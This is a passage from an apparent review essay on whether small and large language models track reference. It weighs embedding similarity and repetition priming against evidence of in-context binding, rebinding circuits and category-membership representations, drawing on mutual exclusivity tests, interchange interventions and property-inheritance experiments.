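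Cacioli's explanation is embedding similarity. The vectors of "wug" and "dax" are alike, so a sentence that mentions the wug makes "dax" more probable, as the simple formula for h′ predicts. A sentence that mentions the dog likewise makes "dog" more probable. The count is 3.1 with no preamble. Adding a sentence about the wug raises it to 6.0, and adding one about the dog lowers it to 0.7. A sentence about both leaves it at 2.7, close to where it started, as one would expect if the two effects largely cancelled out.

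Swapping the order made little difference. Neither ME nor the simplest version of the similarity account predicts that order should matter. The small drop from 2.7 to 2.3 may have occurred because "dog" is closer to the blank in the swapped version and might have slightly more influence there.

The diagnostic gave the same pattern in all nine cells, so the pattern does not depend on one model size or training length. However, the prompts it compares differ in more than one way, because leaving out the dog removes both a possible referent and the boost that "dog" gets from being mentioned.

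### A rule for other tests

Cacioli concludes more generally that an effect that looks pragmatic is not pragmatic if it survives after the experimenter removes the context that is supposed to produce it. Pragmatics is the part of understanding that goes beyond the literal meaning of words and depends on the situation, such as working out which object a speaker has in mind.

For ME, the relevant context is the sentence that sets up a choice between two objects. The ME-like answers still appeared without that sentence, and they became more common when only its nonce word remained. By Cacioli's rule, these answers cannot have come from a choice between the objects.

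Cacioli proposes using the same method on any prompt-based test of pragmatic ability, and names two candidates. One is scalar implicature, such as inferring from "some of the biscuits are gone" that not all of them are. Speakers imply this because they could have said "all", but the implication is weaker when nobody cares about the difference. Suppose a model prefers a continuation in which some biscuits are left. An experimenter could remove the part of the story that makes the exact number matter and see whether the preference changes. If it doesn't, the preference may come from the ordinary associations of the word "some".

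The other candidate is presupposition accommodation. When a colleague says "my sister is visiting", listeners who did not know the colleague had a sister accept that she exists and carry on. A model that assigns a high probability to a later mention of the sister might have made the same adjustment, or the first use of "sister" might just have made the word more likely to recur. Telling these apart would require a version of the text that contains the word but does not presuppose that the sister exists, such as one in which the colleague wonders what having a sister would be like.

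In both cases the experimenter has to decide which part of the text is the relevant context, then remove it while changing the individual words as little as possible. This is hard because the words an inference depends on are often also the words that prime the answer.

### Naming a familiar noun makes it more likely

The results with nonce tokens depend on vectors that Cacioli chose. The main pre-registered test avoided this dependence by measuring the probabilities of familiar nouns, whose vectors the models had learned in training.

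The test text mentioned two familiar objects, labelled one of them, and later left a blank for a noun. Cacioli expressed mutual exclusivity as "referential suppression", meaning that once an object has been labelled, its noun should become less probable in the blank, because the next label should belong to the other object. If the objects are a dog and a cup, labelling the dog should lower the probability of "dog", whereas repetition priming predicts that it will rise.

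Labelling a noun primed it in all nine cells, raising its probability in 85% to 100% of the items in each (all p < 2.4 × 10⁻¹³). This test is stronger evidence than the diagnostic that the models lack ME, because the result is so one-sided and no choice of starting vector could have produced it. However, the test with familiar nouns shows that naming something makes its name more likely to recur, and only the nonce tokens show what happens when two different words have similar vectors.

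The finding is consistent with the models' training data, which is repetitive speech. Cacioli tested this link by checking whether the corpus statistics of individual nouns predicted how strongly the models primed each one, and found no relationship (p = 0.70). Cacioli concludes that repetition in the corpus explains why the effect is priming rather than suppression, but that the size of the effect for a given noun depends on something else, probably the other noun in the text or how often the two nouns occur together. The corpus explanation is therefore plausible but largely untested. A direct test would train the same models on speech with the repetition removed.

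Larger models are also prone to this sort of priming. Pucci and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that repeated words may affect models more strongly than they affect people.

One known mechanism that could produce repetition priming is the induction head, a model component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text contains "the dog" and the model has just read another "the", an induction head makes "dog" more probable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on web text selected to contain more or fewer repeated word pairs. The heads developed more strongly when more passages contained a repeated pair, and they did not form when only 30% did. Speech to children contains many near-identical sentences, so it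 ought to help induction heads form.

Induction heads would also promote "dax" in all five nonce-token prompts, because each contains "the dax" and ends in "the". This could help explain why "dax" sometimes beats "dog" with no preamble, but not why the count varies between 0.7 and 6.0, because "the dax" is the same in each version.

It is less clear that Cacioli's least-trained models had time to develop these heads. Aoyama's team found that the number of tokens a model must read before they appear does not depend on its size, and follows a simple formula:

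N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages the model processes at each training step and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 128 tokens, N is about 21 million. Five passes through Cacioli's corpus come to about 20 million tokens. This is only a rough comparison, since other values of B and C would shift the threshold and Aoyama and colleagues derived the formula from web text that their models read once. But the small models with five passes of training showed roughly twice as much priming as the large ones with twenty. If induction heads were the main cause, one would expect the models with more training to show more priming. A simpler mechanism, such as each word adding some of its own vector to h, is probably responsible for a good part of the effect.

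### Repeating it again

Cacioli also ran a dose-response test, varying the number of times the text named the noun from zero to three. Cacioli predicted that each further mention would raise the noun's probability, as it should if repetition causes the priming.

On average, the probability rose in all nine cells, and the trend was statistically significant in each. But the stricter prediction, that the probability would rise at every step for individual items, held clearly in only eight cells. In the large models trained for 20 passes, which were also the best at predicting text, it held for 48% of the items.

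Cacioli thinks, with good reason, that this is not the first sign of ME in models that are finally good enough to show it. ME predicts that the very first mention of a noun should lower its probability. Instead, the first mention raised it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the cell, counting each item separately for each of the five seeds. The reversals came mostly at the second and third mentions, where the models with 20 passes of training showed an increase in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% for those with five passes. However, the lowest figure for the first mention, 60%, also came from the large models with the most training, so the evidence against ME is weaker for those models than in the other cells.

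Cacioli rejects random variation as an explanation because the reversals appeared in all three cells with 20 passes of training and coincided with lower perplexity. Cacioli's preferred explanation is that the better models had learned how adults change the subject. A parent may say "dog" three times in a row but will not go on forever, so in a model that has learned this, each further mention should raise the word's probability by less and may eventually lower it.

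A later study found a similar reversal in much larger models. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters on texts that began with the same noun repeated up to 30 times. When the blank came immediately after the repetitions, the noun's probability rose and then levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested this way. When the blank came in a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is ___", the probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.223 after three copies and dropped to 0.065 after thirty. All 13 models showed this decline, which averaged between 14% and 73% of the peak probability, depending on the model.

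This makes Cacioli's partly failed prediction look less like an oddity of tiny models. It also raises some doubt about the explanation. Wang tested new sentences that specifically called for the repeated word, where a change of subject would be out of place, and the word's probability still fell after many repetitions in all four models. So a decline can occur without any expectation that the speaker will move on. But the declines may not have the same cause, because Wang used far more repetitions than Cacioli's three, and models with a very different training history.

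In tests of four models, Wang also replaced the 30 copies of the noun with words related to it in meaning. The noun's probability was between 0.012 and 0.031 with related words, below 0.001 with random words, and between 0.042 and 0.260 with the 30 copies. Compared with random words, related words raised the noun's probability more than tenfold even though the noun never appeared, but repeating the noun generally raised it much more. The similarity view predicts this order. However, Wang chose the related words by meaning and did not manipulate their vectors, so the result has the same weakness as the priming experiments with ordinary words.

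### Better models prime less

Models that predicted text better tended to show weaker priming. Cacioli's measure is positive for suppression and negative for priming, and its rank correlation with perplexity was −0.533 (p = 0.0002). But the measure stayed negative in every cell, and ME would require positive values.

Cacioli fitted two curves to the 45 models to see whether an even better model would cross over. One, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, reaches zero priming at a perplexity of about 5.7. Cacioli considers this well out of reach for a model that has learned general patterns and not simply memorised its training text. The other is a straight line and never reaches zero. Even at a perplexity of 1, which would mean predicting every token with certainty, it predicts 0.50 nats of priming, enough to multiply a noun's probability by about 1.6.

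The curves describe the same data but give different predictions outside its range. The best model had a perplexity of 15.2, so both predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, and I would not put much weight on either.

 

### The limits Cacioli sets

Cacioli argues that the kind of input limits which ways of handling reference a model can learn, and that ME probably needs something for the words to refer to, which text alone does not supply. Cacioli does not argue that learning from text can never produce an understanding of reference, or that children must be born with ME.

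One limit is that all 45 models learned from a single corpus. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child receives, uses a larger collection of ten million words that also includes books and subtitles, which may introduce and repeat nouns differently. Another limit is that transcripts of speech to children still carry some information about the scene, since they mark changes of speaker and contain words like "this" and "there".

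Cacioli also acknowledges that the choice of starting vectors for the nonce tokens affects the size of the nonce-token results, though not their direction. This matters because Cacioli attributes those results to the vectors. If similarity between "wug" and "dax" produces the high score in the nonce-only condition, making their vectors less alike should lower that score.

The last limit is model size. Cacioli's largest model has 33.5 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the smallest model in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced binding. Cacioli sees no sign in the trend that a switch to mutual exclusivity is approaching, but cannot rule one out in models orders of magnitude larger.

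## The case that models track reference

The main evidence that models track reference comes from a different kind of test. The experimenter pairs items at random, states the pairs in the text, and chooses new pairs for every text. A model can't use similarity between words to find the answer, because a word's partner in one text is no more likely than any other word to be its partner in the next. Large models still find the right partner nearly every time.

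Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight lines that each paired a noun with an action word. After 64 random tokens, the text ended with "The task for [noun] is:", using one of the eight nouns. The open model Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct action the highest score in 97.9% of trials. All eight actions had appeared in the text, so a model that relied only on repetition priming would be right about one time in eight.

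The simple formula from the case for similarity shows why such a model could not do better. Take the texts "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam", each followed by the question "Who loves pie?" Suppose that each word w adds a fixed multiple a_w of its embedding to h, wherever it stands. "Ann" then leads "Pete" by

ln p(Ann) − ln p(Pete) = (Σ a_w e_w) · (u_Ann − u_Pete)

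The two texts contain the same words, so the lead is the same in both. But the right answer is Ann in the first and Pete in the second, so the model would get exactly one right. Giving more weight to later words would help only by luck, because both texts mention Pete first and Ann second. A model has to use the pairing to answer both questions correctly.

Not every model can do this. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that Pythia-70M could not reliably recall even a single pair, answering correctly 7% of the time when guessing would give 4%. Across eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as N^0.82, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied that number of pairs by about 1.8.

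Training matters as well as size. A model with only 5 million parameters learned to hold three or four pairs when Ravulapalli and Chadha trained it on this task alone. All of Cacioli's models are smaller than Pythia-70M, so their failure to show mutual exclusivity (ME) is weak evidence about models that can bind, but their size alone does not explain the failure.

A wrong answer does not prove that a model failed to bind. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal vectors. When the models named the wrong action, the probes still recovered the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. In 15 of 16 models, the probes' answers changed to match when the researchers kept the eight lines fixed and changed only the noun in the question.

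A probe can find information that the model never uses. So the researchers also pushed each model's internal vectors towards the answer the probe had found, without giving the model the correct answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. A model could likewise link the right items in a nonce-word test but score low because it did not use the link.

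### How a model finds Ann

In outline, a model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" binds the items and retrieves the answer in these steps:

1. At "Pete", the model starts with the embedding of "Pete", and its layers add information about where the word stands in the text.
2. At "jam", the layers draw in information from the words before it. They do this through attention, the operation by which a model copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at "jam" now records the food and something that ties it to Pete.
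3. The same happens at "Ann" and "pie", with a different tie.
4. At "pie" in the question, the model picks up the tie that belongs to the earlier "pie".
5. At the last position, attention follows this tie back to "Ann" and raises the probability of "Ann" as the next word.

In the earlier formula, "Ann" gets a large weight a here and "Pete" a small one, and swapping the foods would swap the weights.

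It is harder to establish how the model ties a word to its referent, because its answers don't show this. Researchers test it with an interchange intervention. They run the model on an original text and a counterfactual one, and save its internal vectors. Then they run the original again, replace the vector at one position with the vector from the counterfactual, and let the model finish. If the answer changes to the one predicted by a hypothesis about what information the vector carries, the vector carries that information and the model uses it.

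Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used this method in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In their main example, the text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks for the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same marker, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vector of each:

vector at a person = f(person) + b(k)

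vector at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To find Bob's city, the model looks for the country whose marker has the same k as Bob's.

The hypothesis makes a precise prediction. If c(1) − c(0) is added to the vector at "France" and subtracted from the vector at "Thailand", the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples with varying names and countries, so that the particular words cancelled out. They did the same for the people's markers. The model was LLaMA-30B, released by Meta in 2023, and its accuracies, in percent, were:

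| Markers swapped | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of markers reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that similarity isn't the whole explanation. The text was the same in every row, so the embeddings of "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" were the same, and so was the similarity between any two of them. Only the markers changed, and the answers changed to match them.

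The markers also work well outside the sentences they come from. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, LLaMA-30B answered 88% of the questions about capitals correctly after the researchers replaced its markers with their own estimates. It scored 71% with markers taken from a task about coloured shapes and 31% with random vectors.

Similarity still matters, but between markers rather than words. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly the same marker, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

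Models can also link information without binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, a different model, Tulu-13B, stored each option's letter directly with the option, without a shared marker.

### Three ways to retrieve a partner

Two or three pairs are too few to show what a marker records. If the model retrieves the country from "the second pair", the marker may record only a position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms.

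The positional mechanism finds the group's place in the list and returns the item there. The lexical mechanism looks for the exact word that the question uses, not a similar one, and returns its partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

A model that reads from left to right needs something like the third. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because the model has not read that word yet. The link is stored at "tea" instead, as a pointer to "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model follows that pointer back to the name.

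In ordinary use, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of texts like these:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last position of the counterfactual, just before the model retrieves an answer, and put it into the run on the original. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

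| What the vector carries | What it leads to in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: "the second group" | The food in the second group | jam |
| Word: "Ann" | The food that Ann loves | ale |
| Pointer: "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | The answer to the original question | tea |

The researchers tested whether the last position contains a pointer to the answer or already contains the answer itself, "pie". They replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod". If the position contained the answer, the model would have output "cod". It did not, as one would expect of a pointer, because "cod" does not occur in the original. When they moved the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod".

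They ran the main experiment on nine models with two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern was much the same throughout. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism was strong for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were items close to the right position, which suggests that the models tracked position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for some of this imprecision.

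Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a small formula to predict how likely the language model was to choose each item i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centered on the position i_P that the positional mechanism picks out, and its width σ varies with that position. The square brackets equal 1 for the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism picks out and 0 for all others. The weights of these two mechanisms also depend on the item's position.

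The researchers report 95% agreement between this formula and the model Gemma-2-2B on the music task. This score measures how closely two sets of probabilities match, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), not the share of answers the formula predicted. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all 20 items (0.50).

The weakness in the middle of long lists matters little for nonce-word tests, since most of them mention only two objects. But the result shows that "the model binds" can mean several things. A model that picks the second object because it is second uses the structure of the text rather than word similarity, yet it could go wrong when the order of mention is misleading.

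### When the pairs change

In the tasks so far, the correct answer always appears in the text next to the word being asked about, so the model may merely be linking neighbours. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which linking neighbours gives the wrong answer. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The model is then told to swap the items in boxes S and R, and asked what box R contains. The answer is the sock, which appears in the text only alongside box S.

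Oh and Demberg found that after the swap, the model keeps its original record of the boxes and redirects the search when the question arrives, rather than rewriting the whole record straight away. When asked about box R, the model in effect looks up box S.

In Gemma-2-9B, they traced this to a small set of attention heads. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89 with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, while the whole model reached 1.00. Random sets of 38 heads reached 0.34, about what guessing among three objects would give.

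One group of these heads passes on the answer's position in the text rather than the answer itself. Oh and Demberg took the group's attention pattern from a counterfactual text, in which the answer was in the first box mentioned, and copied it into the model's run on the original text. The first box in the original text held the rabbit, and the raw score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds by nearly 900 relative to a word whose score stays the same. In a control where only the objects differed, the score of the counterfactual's object rose by 0.26.

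The circuit varies between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads seem to match a marker at the question with markers on the boxes and objects. When Oh and Demberg changed the marker at the question, the heads' main focus moved to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the markers on both sides reduced this to 12%, as expected if the heads match markers. The evidence for matching is weaker in two Llama models, where changing both sides did not cancel the effect. The experiments also used only boxes named by letters, single-token objects, and mostly one swap, so their text was much simpler than ordinary prose.

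Removing an object is harder for models than swapping two. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that models put the relevant facts together only once the question is clear. But they found that models handle the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" crudely, by attaching a kind of tag to "jar" that makes the word less likely as an answer relative to the other objects, whichever box the question is about.

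The standard test could not reveal this because each object occurs in only one box, so removing the jar from box 2 has the same result as removing it altogether. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new items. In one set, the hat is in box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from box 0, which has no hat. Asked what box 3 contains, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. In another set, the text says to remove an object from one box and put it into another. CodeLlama-13B left the object out in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%.

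These models are no longer recent. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that newer frontier models can do a binding task that the older models it examines failed, which suggests that binding has improved. Still, the "remove" result is a reason for caution about the reference view, because the same model can track which object is in which box and yet handle an instruction about that object by the word alone.

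### A perfect score without the mechanism

Whether a model learns to bind may depend on how predictable its training data are. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) examined this by training small models from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, using these sequences to control exactly what a token's identity revealed.

The first task has two rules. In ABA, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. With real words in place of the tokens, a model should continue "cat sun cat, key map" with "key" and "cat sun sun, key map" with "map". A model that has learned the rules must compare the third word with the two before it.

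Li and Webb measured whether a model does this with the flip rate. They averaged the internal vectors at the third word over many ABA sequences and over many ABB sequences. Then they took a new ABA sequence, subtracted the ABA average from its vector at that position, and added the ABB average:

z → z − mean(ABA) + mean(ABB)

They did this at every layer, and did the reverse for ABB sequences. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the model stores the rule in a form that does not depend on particular words, and that it uses this stored rule to answer.

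The next experiment varied how well a word's identity predicted its role. At one extreme, any word could appear in place A or place B. At the other, half of the words appeared only in place A during training and the other half only in place B. The flip rate fell from 98% to near 0% between these extremes, but accuracy on new sequences like those in training stayed near its maximum.

Suppose, for example, that "cat" and "key" occur only as A, and "sun" and "map" only as B. The model can then identify the rule from the third word alone. If it is an A-word, the rule must be ABA, and the model can repeat the first word of the query. If it is a B-word, the model can repeat the second. This shortcut always gives the right answer as long as the words keep their roles, even though it never compares two words.

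Reversing the words' roles tests whether a model has learned the rule or only memorized which role each word previously played. In "sun cat sun, map key", the rule is ABA, so the answer is "map". But "sun" used to be a B-word, so a model relying on memorized roles answers "key", the second word of the query. In Li and Webb's test of this kind, models with a vocabulary of 100 words and fully predictable roles failed. Models with 10,000 words passed at every level of predictability, probably because 10,000 associations are harder to learn than the rule.

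High accuracy doesn't always show how a model solves a task, even when words have no fixed roles. With 100 words and two rules, models had a flip rate of only 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy, but with ten rules the flip rate was 95%. Much longer training eventually raised the flip rate in the models with small vocabularies, so a model may first solve a task by association and start using the rule later.

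In the second task, binding, a model reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for "the question is about the first pair" and "the question is about the second pair", and counted how often the model gave the other person's attribute. This rate fell from 100% to 44% as words became restricted to being either entities or attributes.

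The smaller fall makes sense because knowing that "friendly" and "tall" are both attributes does not tell a model which of them belongs to Bob, so it still has to link the right one to him somehow. Even with a flip rate of 44%, the model may have bound the other pairs in a way that the averaged vectors did not capture.

These were small models trained on a single artificial task, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how far the results carry over to large models trained on varied text. Regardless, many words in ordinary language have highly predictable roles, and a model can do very well on familiar sentences by relying on them. High accuracy is therefore evidence of binding only if the test breaks the link between a word and its usual role, for instance by changing who owns what. Nonce tokens also break this link, provided that their starting vectors do not restore it.

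### From stated pairs to exclusion

Even the best evidence for binding does not show that models can do what mutual exclusivity requires. "Ann loves pie" states the pair that the model later retrieves, whereas "There is a dog and a wug. The dax is the ___" does not specify what the dax is. To answer as a child does, a model would have to use the fact that the dog already has a name to infer that "dax" is probably not another name for it, and then choose the other object. Binding could store the result of that inference but does not produce it.

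Retrieving a stated pair and working out a value from a rule may well be separate abilities. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a test, which it calls only suggestive, in which models that were good at one were not necessarily good at the other.

Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can learn to reason by exclusion, though. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on products written with 16 letters whose meanings changed in every sequence. In this algebra, multiplying one letter by different letters always gives different results. So if a, b and c are the only letters, and aa = b and ab = c, then ac must be a, because b and c are already used. Because the meanings kept changing, no letter's embedding could contain the answer.

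On problems that required eliminating letters, the main model was right 97% of the time when given 50 facts. Todd and colleagues also found that separate parts of its internal vectors represented the possible letters and those already ruled out, and they could change its answer by changing either part.

This comes closer to ME than anything in the binding studies, but the training favored it. The model was trained only on the algebra, where each result occurs only once, without exception. In ordinary text, the same animal can be called a dog, a pet and a poodle, so a model trained on such text has weaker evidence that a thing with one name will not get another. None of these binding experiments tested whether such a model makes that inference.

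## The case that similarity and structure work together

Cacioli and the researchers who study binding used different models and tasks, so each side could be right about what it tested. Rodriguez and colleagues go further, claiming that a model can use similarity and structure in the same judgement. If so, a model may still have made an inference even when similarity affects its answer.

The evidence comes from property inheritance, which means extending a property from a category to its members. Someone who hears that dogs have a certain hormone will assume that corgis have it too. That person may reason that corgis are dogs, or may just find corgis similar enough to dogs.

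These explanations are harder to separate than they seem. Hahn and Chater (1998) point out in *Similarity and rules* that any rule can be treated as a measure of similarity, one that counts two things as similar exactly when the rule treats them alike. They propose that rules and similarity differ in how a new case has to match stored knowledge. A rule needs a strict match, so a corgi either is a dog or isn't, while similarity allows partial matches of varying closeness. People who used only the rule would extend a property of dogs equally to every kind of dog, but people who used only similarity might extend it more readily to a wolf than to an unusual breed of dog.

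### Robins, penguins and sofas

People do not strictly follow the rule that whatever is true of all members of a category is true of each one. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that they extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Jönsson and Hampton, in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, describe a related result of Sloman's. People are more convinced that robins have a property when told that all birds have it than when told that all animals do, although both arguments are logically valid.

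Jönsson and Hampton found the same tendency with familiar properties. When 21 students judged whether statements were true, they accepted 72% of general ones, such as "All sofas have backrests", and 51% of narrower ones, such as "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". In a second experiment, each student judged both versions. Students rejected the narrower statement in 56 of the 210 cases where they accepted the general one.

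Sloman concluded that people may compare categories without using a stored hierarchy. But as Rodriguez and colleagues note, Sloman never tested things outside the category, such as bats when the category was birds. Without them, we can't tell whether category membership also matters. It could determine whether people extend a property at all, while similarity determines how confidently they do so.

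### Are corgis daxable?

Rodriguez and colleagues included such non-members when they asked language models about daxable dogs and corgis. A relative probability of "Yes" above 0.5 means the model favoured "Yes" over "No".

They took 2,016 pairs of a category and a member from a database of everyday objects and animals, and added an equal number of pairs with non-members, for a total of 4,032. Half of the non-members were the ones most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. The 28 birds, for example, were matched with 14 non-birds very similar to birds and 14 very different from them. If all the non-birds had been things like cabinets, a model that used only similarity would have seemed to know what a bird is.

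The researchers measured similarity in two ways and built a separate set of pairs for each:

- Word-sense similarity uses vectors from another language model, ALBERT, with a separate vector for each dictionary sense of a word. The animal "bat" and the sports "bat" therefore have different vectors. This measure mainly reflects the contexts in which people use a word.
- SPoSE similarity uses the vectors fitted to people's odd-one-out judgements. The vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors.

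By word sense, "headlight" has a cosine of 0.82 with "vehicle", while "sled" has a cosine of only 0.70, presumably because people often mention headlights when talking about vehicles.

The four models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all trained to follow instructions. They favoured "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members in 84% to 90% of the word-sense pairs and 79% to 85% of the SPoSE pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.42 for word sense and between 0.59 and 0.68 for SPoSE.

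These correlations alone do not prove that the models used similarity. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so a model that used only membership would produce a correlation too. This is a particular problem for SPoSE, because each category's vector is an average that includes its members.

It is more informative to compare members with members and non-members with non-members. Rodriguez and colleagues split the pairs at the median similarity for each category. On average, the models favoured "Yes" more strongly for high-similarity pairs in both groups. Yet the average for members was mostly above 0.5 even when similarity was low, and the average for non-members was seldom above 0.5 even when it was high. The exception was Llama 3 with the SPoSE pairs. Some of the larger Gemma model's answers illustrate the pattern:

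| Question | Member? | Similarity | Relative probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool → shovel | Yes | 0.83 (SPoSE) | 0.99 |
| Garden tool → hose | Yes | 0.72 (SPoSE) | 0.76 |
| Garden tool → spear | No | 0.81 (SPoSE) | 0.55 |
| Garden tool → ham | No | 0.13 (SPoSE) | 0.01 |
| Sea animal → whale | Yes | 0.79 (word sense) | 0.99 |
| Sea animal → coral | Yes | 0.70 (word sense) | 0.74 |
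| Sea animal → aquarium | No | 0.75 (word sense) | 0.42 |
| Sea animal → rack | No | 0.45 (word sense) | 0.05 |

Neither a strict rule nor similarity alone fits these numbers. A strict rule would produce the same answer for shovels and hoses. Similarity alone would rank the spear above the hose and the aquarium above the coral, but the model ranked both pairs in the opposite order.

The researchers also checked that the models paid attention to the property. In this control, they used different nonce properties in the two halves of the question, as in "birds are daxable" and "robins have feps", so the right answer was always "No". The models favoured "No" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just reacting to two related nouns. However, they could do this just by noticing that "daxable" and "feps" are different words, without working out what either one means.

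The models were less sensitive to direction. If all dogs are daxable, then corgis are, but corgis being daxable does not imply that all dogs are. Swapping the two nouns in the category-member pairs changed the models' answers from "Yes" to "No" only 24% to 49% of the time. This suggests that the models often detected that two categories were related without distinguishing which one included the other. Answering "Yes" in both directions isn't necessarily an error, since people also generalise from robins to birds. Rewording the prompt raised the lowest figure from 24% to 55%.

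### Keeping the nouns the same

A defender of the similarity view can object to the choice of measures, since "hose" may be closer than "spear" to "garden tool" in Gemma's own vectors. Rodriguez and colleagues did not use each model's own similarities because every model would have needed a different set of non-members. Their results therefore count against two measures of similarity, and a third might still explain the answers.

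One way round this is to keep the nouns the same and vary the wording around them. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) told models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. They screened ten models that take both images and text for object recognition and understanding of "all" and "some", and used two that passed. Both were most likely to extend the property after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears". Four-year-olds and adults show the same order.

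The similarity between the nouns cannot explain this order, whichever vectors one uses to measure it. But the words "all" and "some" might still favour "Yes" or "No" by themselves. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the models represented statements by what they implied, grouping "every bear" with "all bears" despite the different wording. However, "every" and "all" are similar words, so this finding does not fully answer the objection.

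### Looking for category membership inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a model that registers whether one thing is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search, a version of the interchange intervention that replaces only the part of an internal vector that carries one piece of information. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer is "No", such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and on one whose answer is "Yes", such as the same question about robins.
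2. Rotate the internal vectors, which means describing them with a new set of axes. Information that was spread over many numbers may then lie along only a few axes.
3. Replace the values on those axes in the orchid run with the values from the robin run, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust the rotation over many training examples until the answers change as they should, then test it on new ones.

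If the chosen axes encode "B is a kind of A", the model should now answer "Yes" about orchids. At the best positions, the models answered as predicted in 80% to 90% of test cases, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Because such a flexible training procedure might force a model to give almost any answer, the researchers also ran it with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" as targets in place of "Yes" and "No", which always worked less well.

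The researchers varied the training and test examples to see what information the axes carried. In one version, they trained only on members that were similar to the category and non-members that were not, so either membership or similarity could separate the training examples. They then tested on the opposite cases, dissimilar members and similar non-members, which included hoses and spears. Accuracy fell substantially in every model, so the search had picked up similarity when either cue fitted the training data.

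In another version, Rodriguez and colleagues trained on the full mixture, where only membership gives the right answer in every case. Accuracy was still lower on the hard cases than on the mixture, by 3 to 5 percentage points with word-sense similarity and 17 to 18 with SPoSE. They conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models.

I think that claim is a little too strong. The models' own answers are also worse on the hard cases, and an intervention that relies on a model's normal processing will tend to reproduce its errors, so the drop partly repeats the behavioural result. Although this search found no part of the vector that encoded membership alone, another method might.

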